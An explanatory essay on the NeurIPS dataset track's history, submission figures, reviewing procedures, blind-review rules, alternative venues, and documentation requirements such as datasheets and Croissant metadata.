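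NeurIPS accepted 1,899 papers in 2020, according to Paper Copilot's *nips statistics*, so the 15 or so that the founders counted as dataset and benchmarking papers made up less than 1%. But their count covers a single conference and leaves out papers that introduced a dataset alongside a new method. ImageNet's makers presented their database in 2009 at CVPR, a computer-vision conference, and researchers who built collections of text and speech had had their own conference, LREC, since 1998. Vanschoren and Yeung mentioned the journal *Scientific Data* as another outlet, but objected that such journals concentrate on the data and pay less attention to its relation to machine learning.

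The founders announced the track in 2021, with deadlines on 4 June and 23 August that year, and received 484 papers. Few teams can plan, collect and document a dataset in a few months, so most of the projects were probably already under way, and many of the papers would presumably have been submitted elsewhere if the track had not existed.

NeurIPS was short of dataset papers, though the field as a whole may not have been. The shortage still mattered because NeurIPS is prestigious. Researchers who can publish there with an algorithm but not with a dataset have a good reason to choose the algorithm.

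### Submissions since 2021

The table compares the track with the main conference over the five years when the track was called Datasets and Benchmarks. The track's early figures come from Vanschoren and Yeung's *Announcing the NeurIPS 2021 Datasets and Benchmarks Track Papers* (2021) and from NeurIPS (2022). Its submission figures for 2023 onwards come from NeurIPS's *Reflecting on the 2025 Review Process from the Datasets and Benchmarks Chairs* (2025).

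| Year | Track submissions | Track acceptances | Track acceptance rate | Main-track submissions | Main-track acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 484 | 174 | 36.0% | 9,122 | 25.6% |
| 2022 | 447 | 163 | 36.5% | 10,411 | 25.7% |
| 2023 | 987 | – | – | 12,345 | 26.1% |
| 2024 | 1,820 | about 460 | 25.3% | 15,671 | 25.8% |
| 2025 | 1,995 | 497 | 24.9% | 21,575 | about 25% |

Submissions to the NeurIPS track fell by 8% in 2022, more than doubled in 2023 and grew by 84% in 2024, so NeurIPS is wrong to describe the track, in a second post about the 2025 round, as "doubling submissions annually through 2024". If submissions had doubled every year from the initial 484, the track would have received 3,872 papers in 2024, over twice the real number. The 2022 drop may have happened because authors had two deadlines in the first year and only one in the second.

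Between 2021 and 2024, submissions to the NeurIPS dataset track rose 3.8-fold, while those to the main track rose 1.7-fold. In 2025 the main track grew faster, by 38% compared with 10% for the dataset track. NeurIPS takes the slowdown as a sign that the dataset track has matured and begun to stabilise. That may be right, although the main track is far older and was still growing quickly. Stricter rules on hosting and describing data took effect in the same year and may have put some authors off. Others may have sent papers about evaluation to the main track, which also accepts them.

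The track clearly achieved its narrowest aim, which was to publish more dataset papers. About 80% of the papers it accepted in 2021, or roughly 140, introduced a new dataset, some together with a benchmark. NeurIPS had previously accepted fewer than five such papers a year. In 2025 the share was 84%, or more than 400 papers. These figures don't measure how many of the datasets other researchers went on to use.

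### Whether the reviewing rules were to blame

This growth doesn't show that the old reviewing rules had kept dataset papers out, because the founders changed several things at once in 2021. They wrote new rules, recruited 548 reviewers and 33 area chairs for the track, and held a special symposium. They also announced that NeurIPS wanted dataset papers, which may have mattered more than the new rules.

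A simpler explanation for the earlier shortage is that datasets are expensive to make and earn their makers little respect. The track's organisers partly agreed. In *Announcing the NeurIPS 2022 Datasets & Benchmarks Track*, Thomas, Ghadiyaram and Vanschoren (2022) wrote that the field still undervalued work on data and took it for granted, citing a 2021 paper by Nithya Sambasivan and colleagues, "Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work". A researcher who expects a year of collecting and labelling to count for less than a small improvement to an algorithm will probably never start on the dataset, whatever the reviewing rules are. The track did not make data cheaper to collect, so if this explanation is right, it helped by offering a reward that researchers value.

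Later changes to the track provide a rough test of the two explanations. From 2024 the chairs brought its standards closer to the main track's. In 2025 they recruited reviewers jointly with the main track and adopted most of its procedures. By 2026 the track had the same timeline and overall reviewing process, according to NeurIPS (2026), and it hid authors' names by default. If rules designed for algorithms had been the main obstacle, returning to similar rules should have discouraged dataset authors from submitting. Submissions instead rose slightly in 2025, although more slowly than before.

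The test is rough because the track never fully adopted the main track's rules. Authors who can't anonymise their data may still ask for an exception. Reviewers must be able to open the data, and authors must supply a machine-readable description of it. A paper doesn't need to propose a new method or beat an earlier score. Still, prestige and an open invitation explain the evidence better than the details of reviewing procedure do.

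The founders' complaint about rules therefore still holds in part. Dataset papers do not seem to need a different review process, but they need reviewers who inspect the data and accept a dataset as a contribution in its own right. A separate track does not guarantee such reviewers. After the 2025 decisions, NeurIPS surveyed 851 authors, and a quarter said review quality needed to improve. Their concerns included that reviewers cared more about new methods than about real-world usefulness, which is much the same preference the founders had set up the track to escape.

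### The fear of a second-class track

A separate track can also harm the researchers it is meant to help. Readers may assume that its papers were too weak for the main programme, and the organisers may set a lower bar. Both worries had some basis in 2021, the first year of the NeurIPS track. NeurIPS published the track's papers in separate proceedings and accepted 36% of submissions to it, compared with 26% for the main conference.

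The organisers first addressed the visible differences between the track and the main conference. Since 2022 the track's papers have appeared in the main proceedings, according to NeurIPS's *Datasets and Benchmarks* page, and in the same poster sessions as other papers. In that year's call, NeurIPS (2022) promised a review as stringent as the main conference's but "better suited to datasets and benchmarks". Thomas and colleagues went further, saying that the track was already prestigious and that people treated its papers as first-class work. They were describing their own track after one year, so this is better evidence of what they hoped for than of how hiring committees see such papers.

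The two tracks' acceptance rates converged in 2024, which the chairs present as a first step towards equal standards. But if dataset submissions are stronger on average than algorithm submissions, accepting a quarter of each holds dataset authors to a higher standard. Strong submissions might also explain the high acceptance rate in 2021, since Vanschoren and Yeung were "pleasantly surprised" by the quality of what they received. To compare the standards directly, the organisers would have to give the same papers to reviewers from both tracks.

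The founders wanted rules that suited datasets, but they also wanted people to respect dataset papers as much as any others. These goals conflicted, because the surest way to earn that respect was to adopt the rules that everyone already trusted. The 2025 chairs openly prioritized respect, writing that alignment with those rules would protect the reputation of NeurIPS papers and that it mattered most for work on benchmarks and evaluation, which could often go to either track.

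### From benchmarks to evaluations

In 2026 the track became Evaluations and Datasets because, according to NeurIPS (2026), scientific disputes increasingly depend on how researchers test their systems. Teams working with similar, widely available models often reach different conclusions because they measured different things or made different assumptions, not because one team has a better design. The organisers therefore want researchers to study evaluation as a subject in itself.

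They define evaluation very broadly, as the processes, practices, tools and resources that people use to make "evaluative claims" about AI systems. This definition is nearly circular, and their examples are clearer. These include user studies, simulators, audits and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, as well as datasets and benchmarks. The track still accepts benchmarks as one kind of evaluation, although the word is no longer in its title.

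The change opens the track to papers that build nothing new. Authors can submit a careful repetition of an earlier evaluation, an account of why a popular benchmark fails, or a demonstration that two reasonable ways of testing the same system give different answers, and negative results are welcome. The organisers say they want to attract such papers, which authors might reasonably have sent to the main track under the old title.

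The new scope adds a requirement that dataset papers state which claims their data can support, under which assumptions and with which limits. NeurIPS gives the example of a team that releases a large collection of data without saying what problem it addresses or what anyone could conclude from it. Such a paper gives reviewers too little to judge and may fall outside the track. Datasets meant only for training are still eligible, but NeurIPS (2026), in its FAQ for authors, asks for a demonstration that they improve results on a stated task and measure, not just a claim that they have the "potential" to help.

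The organisers sorted five published papers by their main contribution to show where the boundary between the tracks lies. The 2009 ImageNet paper belongs in the dataset track because it introduced a dataset and showed its value in three tasks. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) also belongs there because it used experiments to expose failures in medical applications. A 2023 paper on ten-day weather forecasts belongs in the main track because its main contribution was a better forecast, although it also included specialised measures, such as how well a system predicts extreme events.

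Two theoretical papers about fairness are harder to assign to a track. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues defined a way to measure whether an algorithm treats individuals fairly, and the organisers would put this in the evaluation track because it creates a new metric. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved that an algorithm generally cannot satisfy several fairness criteria at once. Their result matters to anyone who evaluates algorithms, but the organisers would send it to the main track because it is a negative result reached by proof instead of experiment. Authors can't switch tracks after submitting, and the organisers may reject a misplaced paper without review.

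Requiring dataset papers to demonstrate a convincing use has a drawback, because makers can't foresee every good use of their data. The 2009 ImageNet paper demonstrated some uses, but the competition that made the dataset famous began a year later. A team with an equally rich collection and no worked example would now have trouble getting into the track. But one convincing use is a modest requirement, and without it reviewers would have little to assess besides size. The stroke and diabetes tables on Kaggle also show the risk of letting users decide for themselves what a dataset is good for.

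The renaming shifts the emphasis of the founders' argument. In 2021 they began with the claim that good models need good data, whereas NeurIPS now describes datasets as part of the practice of evaluation "rather than as endpoints in themselves".

### Other places to publish a dataset

LREC, the Language Resources and Evaluation Conference, is the oldest of the main alternatives. It has paired datasets with evaluation in its name since 1998, 28 years before NeurIPS did. Because the conference is about such work, nobody there has to argue that a collection of annotated speech counts as research. But it serves people who work on language, so a dataset of medical images would find few suitable readers there.

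Data journals cover a wider range of subjects than the NeurIPS track. *Scientific Data* publishes descriptions of datasets from across the sciences and does not require authors to report a new finding. A large, well-documented collection that is not tied to a particular machine-learning problem would fit better there.

Several conferences in neighbouring fields now have tracks for dataset papers. KDD, a leading data-mining conference, introduced a datasets and benchmarks track in 2025. ACM Multimedia, which covers images, video and sound, has a dataset track, and CIKM, a conference on information and knowledge management, has a track for "resources", which include software as well as data. There is also a specialised journal, the Journal of Data-centric Machine Learning Research (DMLR). The table draws on the rules in ACM Multimedia's *Call for Dataset Papers* (2026), CIKM's *Resource Papers*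 (2026) and DMLR's guidelines.

| Venue | Length limit | What reviewers judge |
|---|---|---|
| ACM Multimedia dataset track | 6 pages, plus references | Originality, complexity and diversity of the data; usefulness; quality of the description |
| CIKM resource track | 4 pages including appendices, plus references | Novelty, availability, usefulness, predicted impact |
| DMLR | None | Soundness, scientific value, clarity, documentation |

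All three show reviewers the authors' names, which NeurIPS now does only as an exception. ACM Multimedia states that its criteria for datasets differ from those for regular papers, and it asks for a baseline (a reference result from an existing method) only where one makes sense. CIKM asks its reviewers unusually practical questions, such as whether the examples in a tutorial resemble real uses, how many researchers are likely to want the resource, and whether that number will grow or shrink. It also requires a DOI for every dataset, which would prevent some of the citation problems that Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues found.

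ACM Multimedia also shows that a dedicated track can bring more dataset papers to a conference. Fliegel, Constantin and Torres Vega, who review multimedia datasets for the field's professional association, found no sessions devoted to datasets in 2023 and three in 2024, with 17 papers in total. In 2025 the dataset track received 263 submissions and accepted 123, or 47%, nearly twice the rate at NeurIPS. The organisers expected the 2026 acceptance rate to be similar to that of their regular track.

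Between 2024 and 2025, the number of ACM Multimedia papers with "dataset" in the title rose from 28 to 106, while the number with the word in the abstract rose only from 687 to 869. Fliegel and colleagues call these counts only approximate and read them as a sign of growing emphasis on datasets. But the difference between the two increases suggests that the track mostly changed how authors presented their work. More researchers presented a dataset as their main contribution because the conference now had a place for such papers, and they probably didn't make almost four times as many datasets in a year. The first NeurIPS round fits the same explanation, since it drew hundreds of submissions within months of the announcement.

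DMLR's founders started the journal because they were dissatisfied with the limits of the NeurIPS track. In their announcement, they pointed out that the track ran only once a year and had rejected more than 60% of submissions in 2022. Authors who had improved a rejected paper then had to wait a year to resubmit it there, which the founders thought especially discouraging for students. They also wanted room for longer papers and for research on how to collect, label and clean data, as well as on finished datasets.

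Authors can submit to the journal DMLR at any time and write as much as they need, and the reviews become public after the decision. But a decision usually takes four to six months and may take ten, whereas NeurIPS authors in 2026 waited about four and a half. A researcher rejected by NeurIPS could also try another conference while a journal review might still be under way. DMLR works best as a complement to conferences. Authors may submit an expanded version of a conference paper if more than 30% of the content is new. DMLR also took its documentation requirements for new datasets from the NeurIPS track, so authors can reuse much of what they have already prepared.

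ICLR and ICML, the two conferences closest to NeurIPS in subject and standing, have not created a separate track for dataset papers. ICLR lists datasets and benchmarks among the subject areas authors can choose when submitting a paper, and ICML has also handled such papers through its ordinary review. This avoids suggesting that dataset papers are second-class, but it leaves their authors more dependent on reviewers who may be used to judging algorithms. Now that NeurIPS runs both of its tracks in nearly the same way, the main advantage of its separate track is that the organisers can tell a whole group of reviewers what to look for in a dataset.

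## How reviewers judge a paper whose contribution is a dataset

NeurIPS asks reviewers to judge dataset papers on quality, clarity, significance and originality, the same four criteria it uses for algorithms, but these are harder to apply to a dataset. Reviewers of an algorithm can follow a proof or compare the method's score with earlier ones, whereas a collection of labelled images has no proof or score to beat, and most of its possible flaws would have arisen during collection.

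### Correctness, novelty and significance

A dataset is correct if its labels match what the examples show, the paper describes the data accurately, and the data can support the authors' claims about it. Reviewers can assess the claims by reading, but checking labels takes labour and often specialist knowledge. A reviewer who rechecks 100 random labels and finds three wrong can conclude only that the true error rate probably lies between about 1% and 9%. Some faults, like the unknown origin of Kaggle's stroke table, don't show up in the data.

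Almost any dataset contains examples that nobody has published before, so reviewers need a stricter test of novelty. In its 2026 reviewing guidelines, NeurIPS looks for a subject, a range of tasks or a way of collecting data that "enables new evaluative claims". Recordings of a previously unrecorded bird would qualify only if researchers could use them to learn something about their systems.

Reviewers judge a dataset's significance largely by predicting whether other people will use it. In 2016, ACL, a conference on language processing, had reviewers rate the expected impact of any accompanying dataset from 1 to 5 on its review form, reprinted in *A Dataset of Peer Reviews (PeerRead)* (2018). A 5 meant that the data should change which projects other people undertake, and a 3 meant that someone might find it useful. Reviewers had to state their predictions clearly, but they had no better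 basis for making them than they had without the scale.

Data journals and archives have not settled what reviewers should check either. *What Constitutes Peer Review of Data* (2017) compared 39 published policies. All but one mentioned reviewing the data, but only 23 covered whether others could reuse it, 18 covered errors and one covered whether the values were plausible. Aroyo, Locatello and colleagues (2025) wrote in *NeurIPS Datasets & Benchmarks* that without clear guidelines and automated checks, reviewers for their own track judge datasets inconsistently and may overlook valuable ones.

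Reviewers may judge a dataset by its size when they can't easily judge its quality. *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (Winata, Anugraha and colleagues, 2025) mentions anecdotes of reviewers rejecting papers because the dataset was small or covered too few languages. It argues that reviewers should ask whether a dataset is good enough for its stated purpose, which size alone doesn't determine. The evidence that reviewers favour size is thin, but the principle is sound and resembles the one NeurIPS adopted in 2026.

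### From desk checks to a decision

For the 2026 track, abstracts are due on 4 May and papers on 6 May, along with the final data and code. The organisers then run desk checks and can reject a paper before any reviewer reads it. They reject submissions that clearly lack a valid description of the data in the Croissant format, and may also reject a paper if reviewers can't open its data without asking the authors.

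Reviewers bid for papers they would like to review, and the organisers use these bids when assigning papers. Each reviewer must then check for conflicts of interest and tell the area chair if the subject is outside their expertise. They have from 29 May to 25 June to write their reviews and may not pass the work to anyone else. For the birdsong paper, they should open the recordings, read an automated report on the metadata and judge for themselves whether the paper describes the data's limits and biases. If they suspect an ethical problem they can't assess, such as a lack of consent from people in the data, they can ask for a specialist ethics review.

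At NeurIPS, authors see the reviews on 22 July and have until 27 July to reply. Authors, reviewers and the area chair then discuss the paper for a week, and the reviewers and area chair continue for another week without the authors. Reviewers should revise their assessments if the reply changed their minds. The area chair writes a summary and recommendation by 17 August, and the authors learn the decision on 24 September. NeurIPS publishes the reviews of accepted papers without the reviewers' names.

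Area chairs make the initial decision with guidance from a senior area chair, according to NeurIPS's *2025 Area Chair (AC) Guidelines* (2025). They don't simply average the scores. In 2025 the track had 281 area chairs, who handled about seven papers each, and 41 senior area chairs, who oversaw about 49 each.

### Why the 2025 chairs ranked papers

Scores were a poor guide to acceptance in the NeurIPS dataset track in 2025. Reviewers gave each paper an overall score from 1 to 6. NeurIPS's *2025 Reviewer Guidelines* (2025) define 3 as a borderline reject and 4 as a borderline accept, both to be used sparingly, and 5 as an accept. The average score was 4.25, slightly above a borderline accept, but the track accepted only about a quarter of submissions. The chairs must therefore have rejected many papers that reviewers had leaned towards accepting.

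The track's chairs reported that scores were higher and closer together than in the main track, though their post gives no main-track average. NeurIPS's explanation is that dataset papers are less often "technically incorrect" than papers about algorithms, and that their merit is more a matter of opinion. A dataset that fills a gap in a small field may be worth as much as one that serves a popular field, and reviewers have no agreed way to compare them.

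The wording of the scale probably contributed. It reserves a 2 for papers with faults such as technical flaws, weak evaluation or poor reproducibility, so a competent paper about a dataset that nobody needs would tend to get at least a 3. Some reviewers may also have raised their scores just to end an argument with the authors. NeurIPS says the main track's chairs noticed reviewers doing this, then staying silent or critical in private.

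Perhaps dataset papers are wrong about as often as other papers and reviewers miss the errors. The brain-tumour collection on Kaggle looked usable until researchers matched its images to patients, which few reviewers would have time to do. Dataset papers may therefore get high scores partly because faults in a dataset are hard to find.

To separate papers with similar scores, the chairs asked each senior area chair to discuss the papers with the area chairs and then rank them. Senior area chairs did the same in 2024, but explained their rankings in a live meeting. In 2025 they filled in a form instead, and had to describe in detail the merits of any paper below the 4.25 average.

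Ranking makes people choose between papers with the same score, and the written case gives a niche dataset a chance when its reviewers were lukewarm. But a busy senior area chair can avoid writing these cases by favouring papers that scored well. A paper's rank also depends on the others in its group, so a good dataset can rank low if the others are better. The chairs had still not defined the "impact and scientific relevance" they wanted from accepted papers, and said future guidelines should describe these criteria better.

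### From single-blind to double-blind review

Because many datasets can't be anonymised, the founders required single-blind review in 2021, with the authors' names visible to reviewers. Unusually, papers and reviews were also visible to everyone during the review period so that other researchers could comment, according to NeurIPS (2021).

NeurIPS relaxed the rule gradually. In 2022 it allowed anonymous submissions where reviewers could assess the work equally well without names. By 2023 it let authors choose whether to submit anonymously and no longer showed papers to the public during review. Authors still had this choice in 2025, but double-blind review became the default in 2026. NeurIPS (2026) explains that it made this change because the track now covers much more than datasets. A paper that criticises a metric, for example, usually has no data website that would identify its authors.

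Authors may still choose single-blind review if their paper centres on a dataset that they can't anonymise for scientific or ethical reasons, for instance because the site hosting it reveals where they work. Reviewers are asked to judge whether the reason is good enough. Benchmark papers must be double-blind, but if a benchmark builds on existing code that identifies the authors, they only need to hide their names as well as they can.

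There is good evidence that authors' names influence reviewers, although it comes from ordinary papers rather than dataset papers. WSDM, a conference on web search and data mining, compared reviewers who knew the authors' names with reviewers who did not. *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (2017) found that those who knew the names were more likely to favour papers by famous authors or from top universities and companies. ICLR began hiding authors' names in 2018. *Does double-blind peer review reduce bias?* (2021) examined 5,027 ICLR submissions and found that the most prestigious authors' scores fell after the change.

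Being able to find out who wrote a paper may have only a small effect on reviewers' scores. *Who Pays for Open Review?* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied over 18,000 submissions to ICLR 2026. Reviewing there is double-blind, but some papers were public before reviewing began, so reviewers could have found the authors' names online. Scores rose with the prestige of the authors' institutions whether or not a paper was already public, but somewhat more steeply if it was. Across the whole range of prestige, the extra rise was between 0.06 and 0.19 points on a scale from 0 to 10. It was statistically significant when the researchers used the average or the most prestigious institution among the authors, but not when they used the first author's. The difference was largest for borderline papers, where a small change can decide the outcome.

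That comparison can't fully separate the effect of an author's name from the quality of the paper. Zhao and colleagues therefore also had five AI models review 600 papers and changed only the description of the author. Four of the models rated the same paper 0.2 to 0.6 points higher when the author was described as famous rather than little known. The experiment isolates the effect of reputation, but only on AI reviewers.

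About 38% of the ICLR papers that received a decision were public before review, so a double-blind rule doesn't always hide who wrote a paper. NeurIPS forbids reviewers to search for the authors, but reviewers may have already seen the paper. The exception for datasets may also favor well-known institutions, because a dataset that can't be separated from its host often comes from a large hospital, company or university whose name could impress reviewers.

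### What reviewers check in each type of paper

The 2026 guidelines divide submissions into eight types, and authors choose the one that best describes their main contribution. The types help reviewers interpret the four general criteria and are not meant as rigid categories. The table summarises the guidance from NeurIPS.

| Type of contribution | What reviewers look for | Particular checks |
|---|---|---|
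| Datasets | Careful collection; a clear account of which claims the data supports | Valid and complete metadata; access without asking the authors; a reason for any single-blind submission |
| Benchmark design and analysis | Sound choice of tasks and test items; a real gap filled | Double-blind only; code, or a good reason for leaving it out |
| Evaluation methods and metrics | Statistical soundness; whether conclusions change under the new method | Double-blind only; code, or a good reason for leaving it out |
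| Evaluation tools | Robust software that others can install and extend | Double-blind only; working code in nearly all cases |
| Documentation and audits of datasets | A method that others could apply to another dataset | Code if the audit is automated |
| Replication and stress tests of evaluations | Systematic analysis; careful controls behind any negative result | Claims that others can verify independently |
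| Data-centred methods and analyses | Careful experiments; new insight into data or evaluation | Claims that others can verify independently |
| Studies with human participants | Sound study design and choice of participants | Ethics approval; confirmation of fair pay |

In 2021 the published criteria were much the same for all submissions: usefulness and quality, documentation, accessibility and ethics. The newer guidance fits different kinds of work better, since reviewers shouldn't reject a study of a flawed metric for lacking new data, or accept a software tool that doesn't run. For datasets, however, the compulsory checks mostly establish that the paperwork is complete and the files open. Reviewers must still judge whether the data were collected well.

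Winata and colleagues think this leaves too much to the individual reviewer. They point out that conference checklists usually accept "yes", "no" or "not applicable", which shows whether authors considered a question but not how well they dealt with it. They propose scoring guides for ten aspects of a dataset, including its sources, its annotators and how the authors checked quality. They tried the guides by hand on 100 papers submitted to the NeurIPS track, and they also want language models to apply them and point reviewers to possible problems.

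In 2026, the NeurIPS dataset track bans reviewers from using language models or AI agents at any stage, because authors share their papers in confidence and researchers have not yet agreed on good practice. The main track is running an experiment in which some reviewers may use approved AI tools, but the dataset track is not part of it. If the organisers find a serious violation, they may reject the reviewer's own submissions. Authors may use language models, but they must disclose any important or unusual use and may not hide instructions in a paper to influence an AI reviewer.

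The ban protects unpublished work, but it also denies reviewers AI help with tedious checks, such as comparing thousands of labels with their written definitions. They can still use ordinary software to look for duplicates. The organisers could run approved AI checks themselves, as they already do with the automated metadata reports, without each reviewer sending a confidential paper to an outside company. The ban will be hard to enforce because the organisers plan to look for AI use mainly in reviews that already seem poor.

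### The 2025 survey

In 2025, NeurIPS surveyed authors and reviewers anonymously, mainly to learn how its new rules on hosting and describing data had worked. Of the 851 authors who answered, 58% agreed that the rules had made reviews fairer or more thorough, and 15% saw little effect. The 25% who wanted better reviews also complained that reviewers engaged too little with their replies or relied on AI-generated feedback. According to NeurIPS, 63% rated the rules as effective or very effective in raising quality standards.

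These answers show that most respondents liked the change, but not that reviews improved. Authors see only the reviews of their own papers and can't know how the same reviewers would have behaved under the old rules. Authors whose papers were accepted probably also think better of their reviewers than those whose papers were rejected, and NeurIPS did not report the two groups' answers separately.

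Only 155 of the track's 2,680 reviewers, about 6%, answered the survey. Of them, 77% said the data was easy to access, while about 10% had trouble, mostly with broken links or very large files. Another 11%, or about 17 people, did not inspect the data and judged the submission from the paper alone. The true share may well be higher, because reviewers who skip part of the job are probably less likely to fill in a survey about it. The survey also did not measure how closely the others looked, so a reviewer who opened a folder and played three recordings would count as having inspected the dataset.

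NeurIPS also concluded that the track lacked reviewers with the right knowledge. Reviewing a medical dataset requires knowledge of the disease as well as machine learning, and few people are expert in both.

### Three invented submissions

The first invented paper presents lung scans from 200 patients with a rare disease, 40 of whom are in the test set. A reviewer should ask how doctors confirmed each diagnosis and whether any patient appears in both the training and test sets. If a program classifies 32 of the 40 test patients correctly, its accuracy is 80%, with a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. With so few test patients, the authors could reasonably claim that the data helps researchers see whether detection is possible at all, but not that it can distinguish between two good programs.

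If the authors make only the modest claim, the dataset deserves serious consideration, since it may be the only one for its disease. They may restrict access to protect patients, provided that an established procedure gives a wide range of people access quickly. NeurIPS suggests a private link or a shared login so that the authors don't learn who the reviewers are. If the hospital's name can't be removed from the data, the paper may also qualify for single-blind review. The main danger is that reviewers who don't know the disease give the paper a cautious 4. Under the 2025 procedure, the senior area chair would then have had to argue for the paper in writing.

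If a team relabels the 10,000 test images of an old benchmark and believes that 600 of the original labels were wrong, reviewers can check its work more easily than they can check most datasets, because they can compare the old and new labels for a sample of the 600. They should also ask whether the annotators could see the old labels, which might have influenced them, and how the team handled disagreements between annotators.

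The relabelled benchmark can be original even though it contains no new images. The paper would be strongest if it rescored well-known methods and showed that their ranking changes. If the ranking stays the same, the finding is less striking but still useful to people who rely on the benchmark. The authors may not present the old images as their own contribution and need not host them again, but the hosting rules would presumably apply to the new labels. If submitted as a benchmark analysis, the paper would have to be double-blind, which should be easy because the data is already public.

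The last team has collected two billion web pages and suggests no particular use for them. The submission could pass every desk check if the files open and the metadata is complete. Because the collection exceeds 4 gigabytes, the team must also supply a small sample, but a small sample can miss rare problems. If one page in a million contains private medical details, the full collection would have about 2,000 such pages, but a sample of 10,000 pages would probably include none.

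Under the 2026 guidelines, reviewers should reject the web collection because it has no stated use, even if they find nothing wrong with the pages. The 2021 criteria did not require a stated use, so thorough documentation might have improved its chances then. The authors could fix the problem by training a model on the pages and showing that it improves on a stated task. They would be unlikely to finish in the five days allowed for a reply, so they would probably have to resubmit the following year.

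## What authors must record about a dataset and where they must host it

The documentation that NeurIPS inspects in its desk checks also matters to anyone who later wants to use the data. Since 2021, the NeurIPS track has asked authors for increasing amounts of it, in several forms that contain different information for users.

### Datasheets, data cards, licences, identifiers and Croissant files

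A datasheet is a document in which a dataset's makers answer a fixed list of questions. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets, taking the idea from the electronics industry. Hardt and Recht list the topics as motivation, composition, collection, cleaning and labelling, uses, distribution and maintenance. The answers are in prose, so the makers can explain that all their patients came from one hospital, or why they threw out a tenth of the recordings. But users have to trust the makers' answers, and a program can't easily search a thousand datasheets for datasets with two annotators per image.

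A data card is a shorter summary, usually on the page where people download the dataset. It helps a user rule out an unsuitable dataset in a minute or two, but leaves out most of the reasoning behind the makers' choices. People outside research also read such documents. *The "Collections as ML Data" Checklist for Machine Learning & Cultural Heritage* (2022) points out that people whose data is in a collection may need them to seek redress.

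A licence states what others may do with the data. Most makers choose a Creative Commons licence. CC BY allows any use that credits the makers, and adding NC rules out commercial use. But a licence can't grant rights that the makers never had, and many datasets contain other people's material. *A Systematic Review of NeurIPS Dataset Management Practices* (Wu, Ajmani and colleagues, 2024) covers 238 dataset papers that the track published from 2021 to 2023, 57% of which drew on existing datasets or other outside sources. MineDojo, for example, was released under new licences, although its material came from YouTube, Reddit and a Minecraft wiki, each of which had its own terms. LAION-5B contained links to images instead of the images themselves. Twenty-four of the papers used the MIT licence, which is meant for software, and some legal scholars doubt that it suits data.

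A persistent identifier, usually a DOI, specifies exactly which dataset a paper refers to, but it doesn't guarantee that the data is still available. In *The State of Data Curation at NeurIPS*, Bhardwaj, Gujral and colleagues (2024) therefore want the metadata to have an identifier too, so that a description survives if the data disappears.

A Croissant file records much of this information in a form that programs can read. *Croissant Baker* (Al Attrach, Fani and colleagues, 2026) explains that the file describes the dataset as a whole, lists its files, gives the name and type of each column, and marks the training and test splits and the labels. A program can then load an unfamiliar dataset without custom code. The Responsible AI extension adds fields for how the makers collected and labelled the data, its biases and limits, and any sensitive content. Most of these fields hold free text,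 so the extension resembles a datasheet divided into labelled sections. A validator can check that the file has the right structure, but not that its statements are true.

### A record for an invented dataset

Suppose a team has made 2,400 ten-second recordings of a rare marsh bird and wants programs to distinguish its song from its alarm call. The table shows a shortened version of the team's Croissant record.

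| Field | Entry | What software can check | What a person must judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| name | MarshCalls 1.0 | The field is filled in | Whether another dataset has a confusingly similar name |
| url | The dataset's page on a repository | The page opens | Whether it will still open in ten years |
| license | CC BY 4.0 | The licence exists | Whether the team owns all the recordings |
| publisher | The team's university | The field is filled in | Whether "publisher" means the university, the repository or the conference |
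| distribution | One archive of 2.3 gigabytes, with a checksum | The file is present and nobody has altered it | Whether the recordings contain the right species |
| recordSet | File name (text), start time (date and time), label (text) | The columns match their stated types | Whether the labels are right |
| Splits | 1,920 training, 480 test | The numbers add up and no file appears twice | Whether the same birds sing in both sets |
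| annotationsPerItem | 2 | The label file has two labels per recording | Whether the two listeners worked independently |
| dataLimitations | "Two marshes, spring only, no recordings in rain" | The field is filled in | Whether the team has left out a serious limit |
| personalSensitiveInformation | "None" | The field is filled in | Whether passing walkers are audible |

Software checks the files and numbers well. In the lower rows, it can do little more than detect blank entries, so it accepts "None" even if a private conversation is audible on one of the recordings.

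People don't always agree on these fields either. *CroissantMiner* (Arda, Yavuz and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to fill in 30 Croissant fields for 102 dataset papers, and at least three volunteers checked each entry against the paper. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, the volunteers' agreement was 0.96 on whether the makers still update the dataset, but only 0.46 on data cleaning and 0.45 on label quality. On the publisher it was −0.09, slightly worse than chance, because they disagreed over whether "publisher" meant the host, the conference or the authors' institution. Croissant needs to define the term more clearly, since more careful reading wouldn't settle the question.

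### How the NeurIPS rules tightened

In 2021 the NeurIPS track required documentation but left its form to the authors. It recommended datasheets, data statements (which cover the speakers and annotators behind a language dataset), accountability frameworks and nutrition labels. Egele and colleagues describe a nutrition label as a standard layout of checklists and statistics about the data. Authors also had to supply a link to the data, licence details and a plan for hosting and maintaining it. *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (2021), a benchmark for detecting unfamiliar objects in images, includes its completed NeurIPS questionnaire and provides a full datasheet and a separate DOI for each of its two sets of images. Bhardwaj and colleagues date the rules on common file formats and persistent identifiers to later years, but the 2021 questionnaire already mentions both.

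Early on, authors could store a dataset in a repository or explain how they would keep it available themselves, according to the checklist in *Dungeons and Data* (2022), a dataset of recorded NetHack games. Winata and colleagues write that NeurIPS tightened its licensing rule the same year, requiring authors to name a valid licence.

In 2024 the chairs encouraged authors to submit a Croissant file, and many found it a burden because the tools were new. In 2025 the chairs made the file compulsory and required authors to host their data either on a repository such as Hugging Face, Kaggle, OpenML or Dataverse (which many universities use for research data) or on their own site, if it would keep the data available for the long term. Aroyo and colleagues wanted reviewers to have a standard description that software could validate, and argued that the platforms now made it "effortless" to produce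 one.

The Croissant files that platforms generate can be incomplete or wrong. Al Attrach and colleagues uploaded seven open datasets, most of them medical, to Hugging Face and Kaggle and examined the resulting files. For a sample of intensive-care records, Hugging Face's file described none of the tables or columns. Kaggle's described them all but labelled four columns as dates, although at least some held the number of minutes since admission. Neither platform filled in a licence or citation automatically. The researchers were presenting their own tool, so they had a reason to choose hard cases, but one of them, Vanschoren, had helped to write the 2025 rule. Hospitals often can't upload patient records to a public platform, so the tool creates the file on the user's own computer.

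For 2026 the chairs extended the requirement to a minimum set of Responsible AI fields, such as limits, biases and intended uses. Few submissions had included any in 2025. *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026* (Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues, 2026) offers authors an online editor and a validator, and lets them link to a section of the paper where necessary. During review, the organisers flag submissions that lack these fields, but they reject submissions without a valid Croissant file before review begins.

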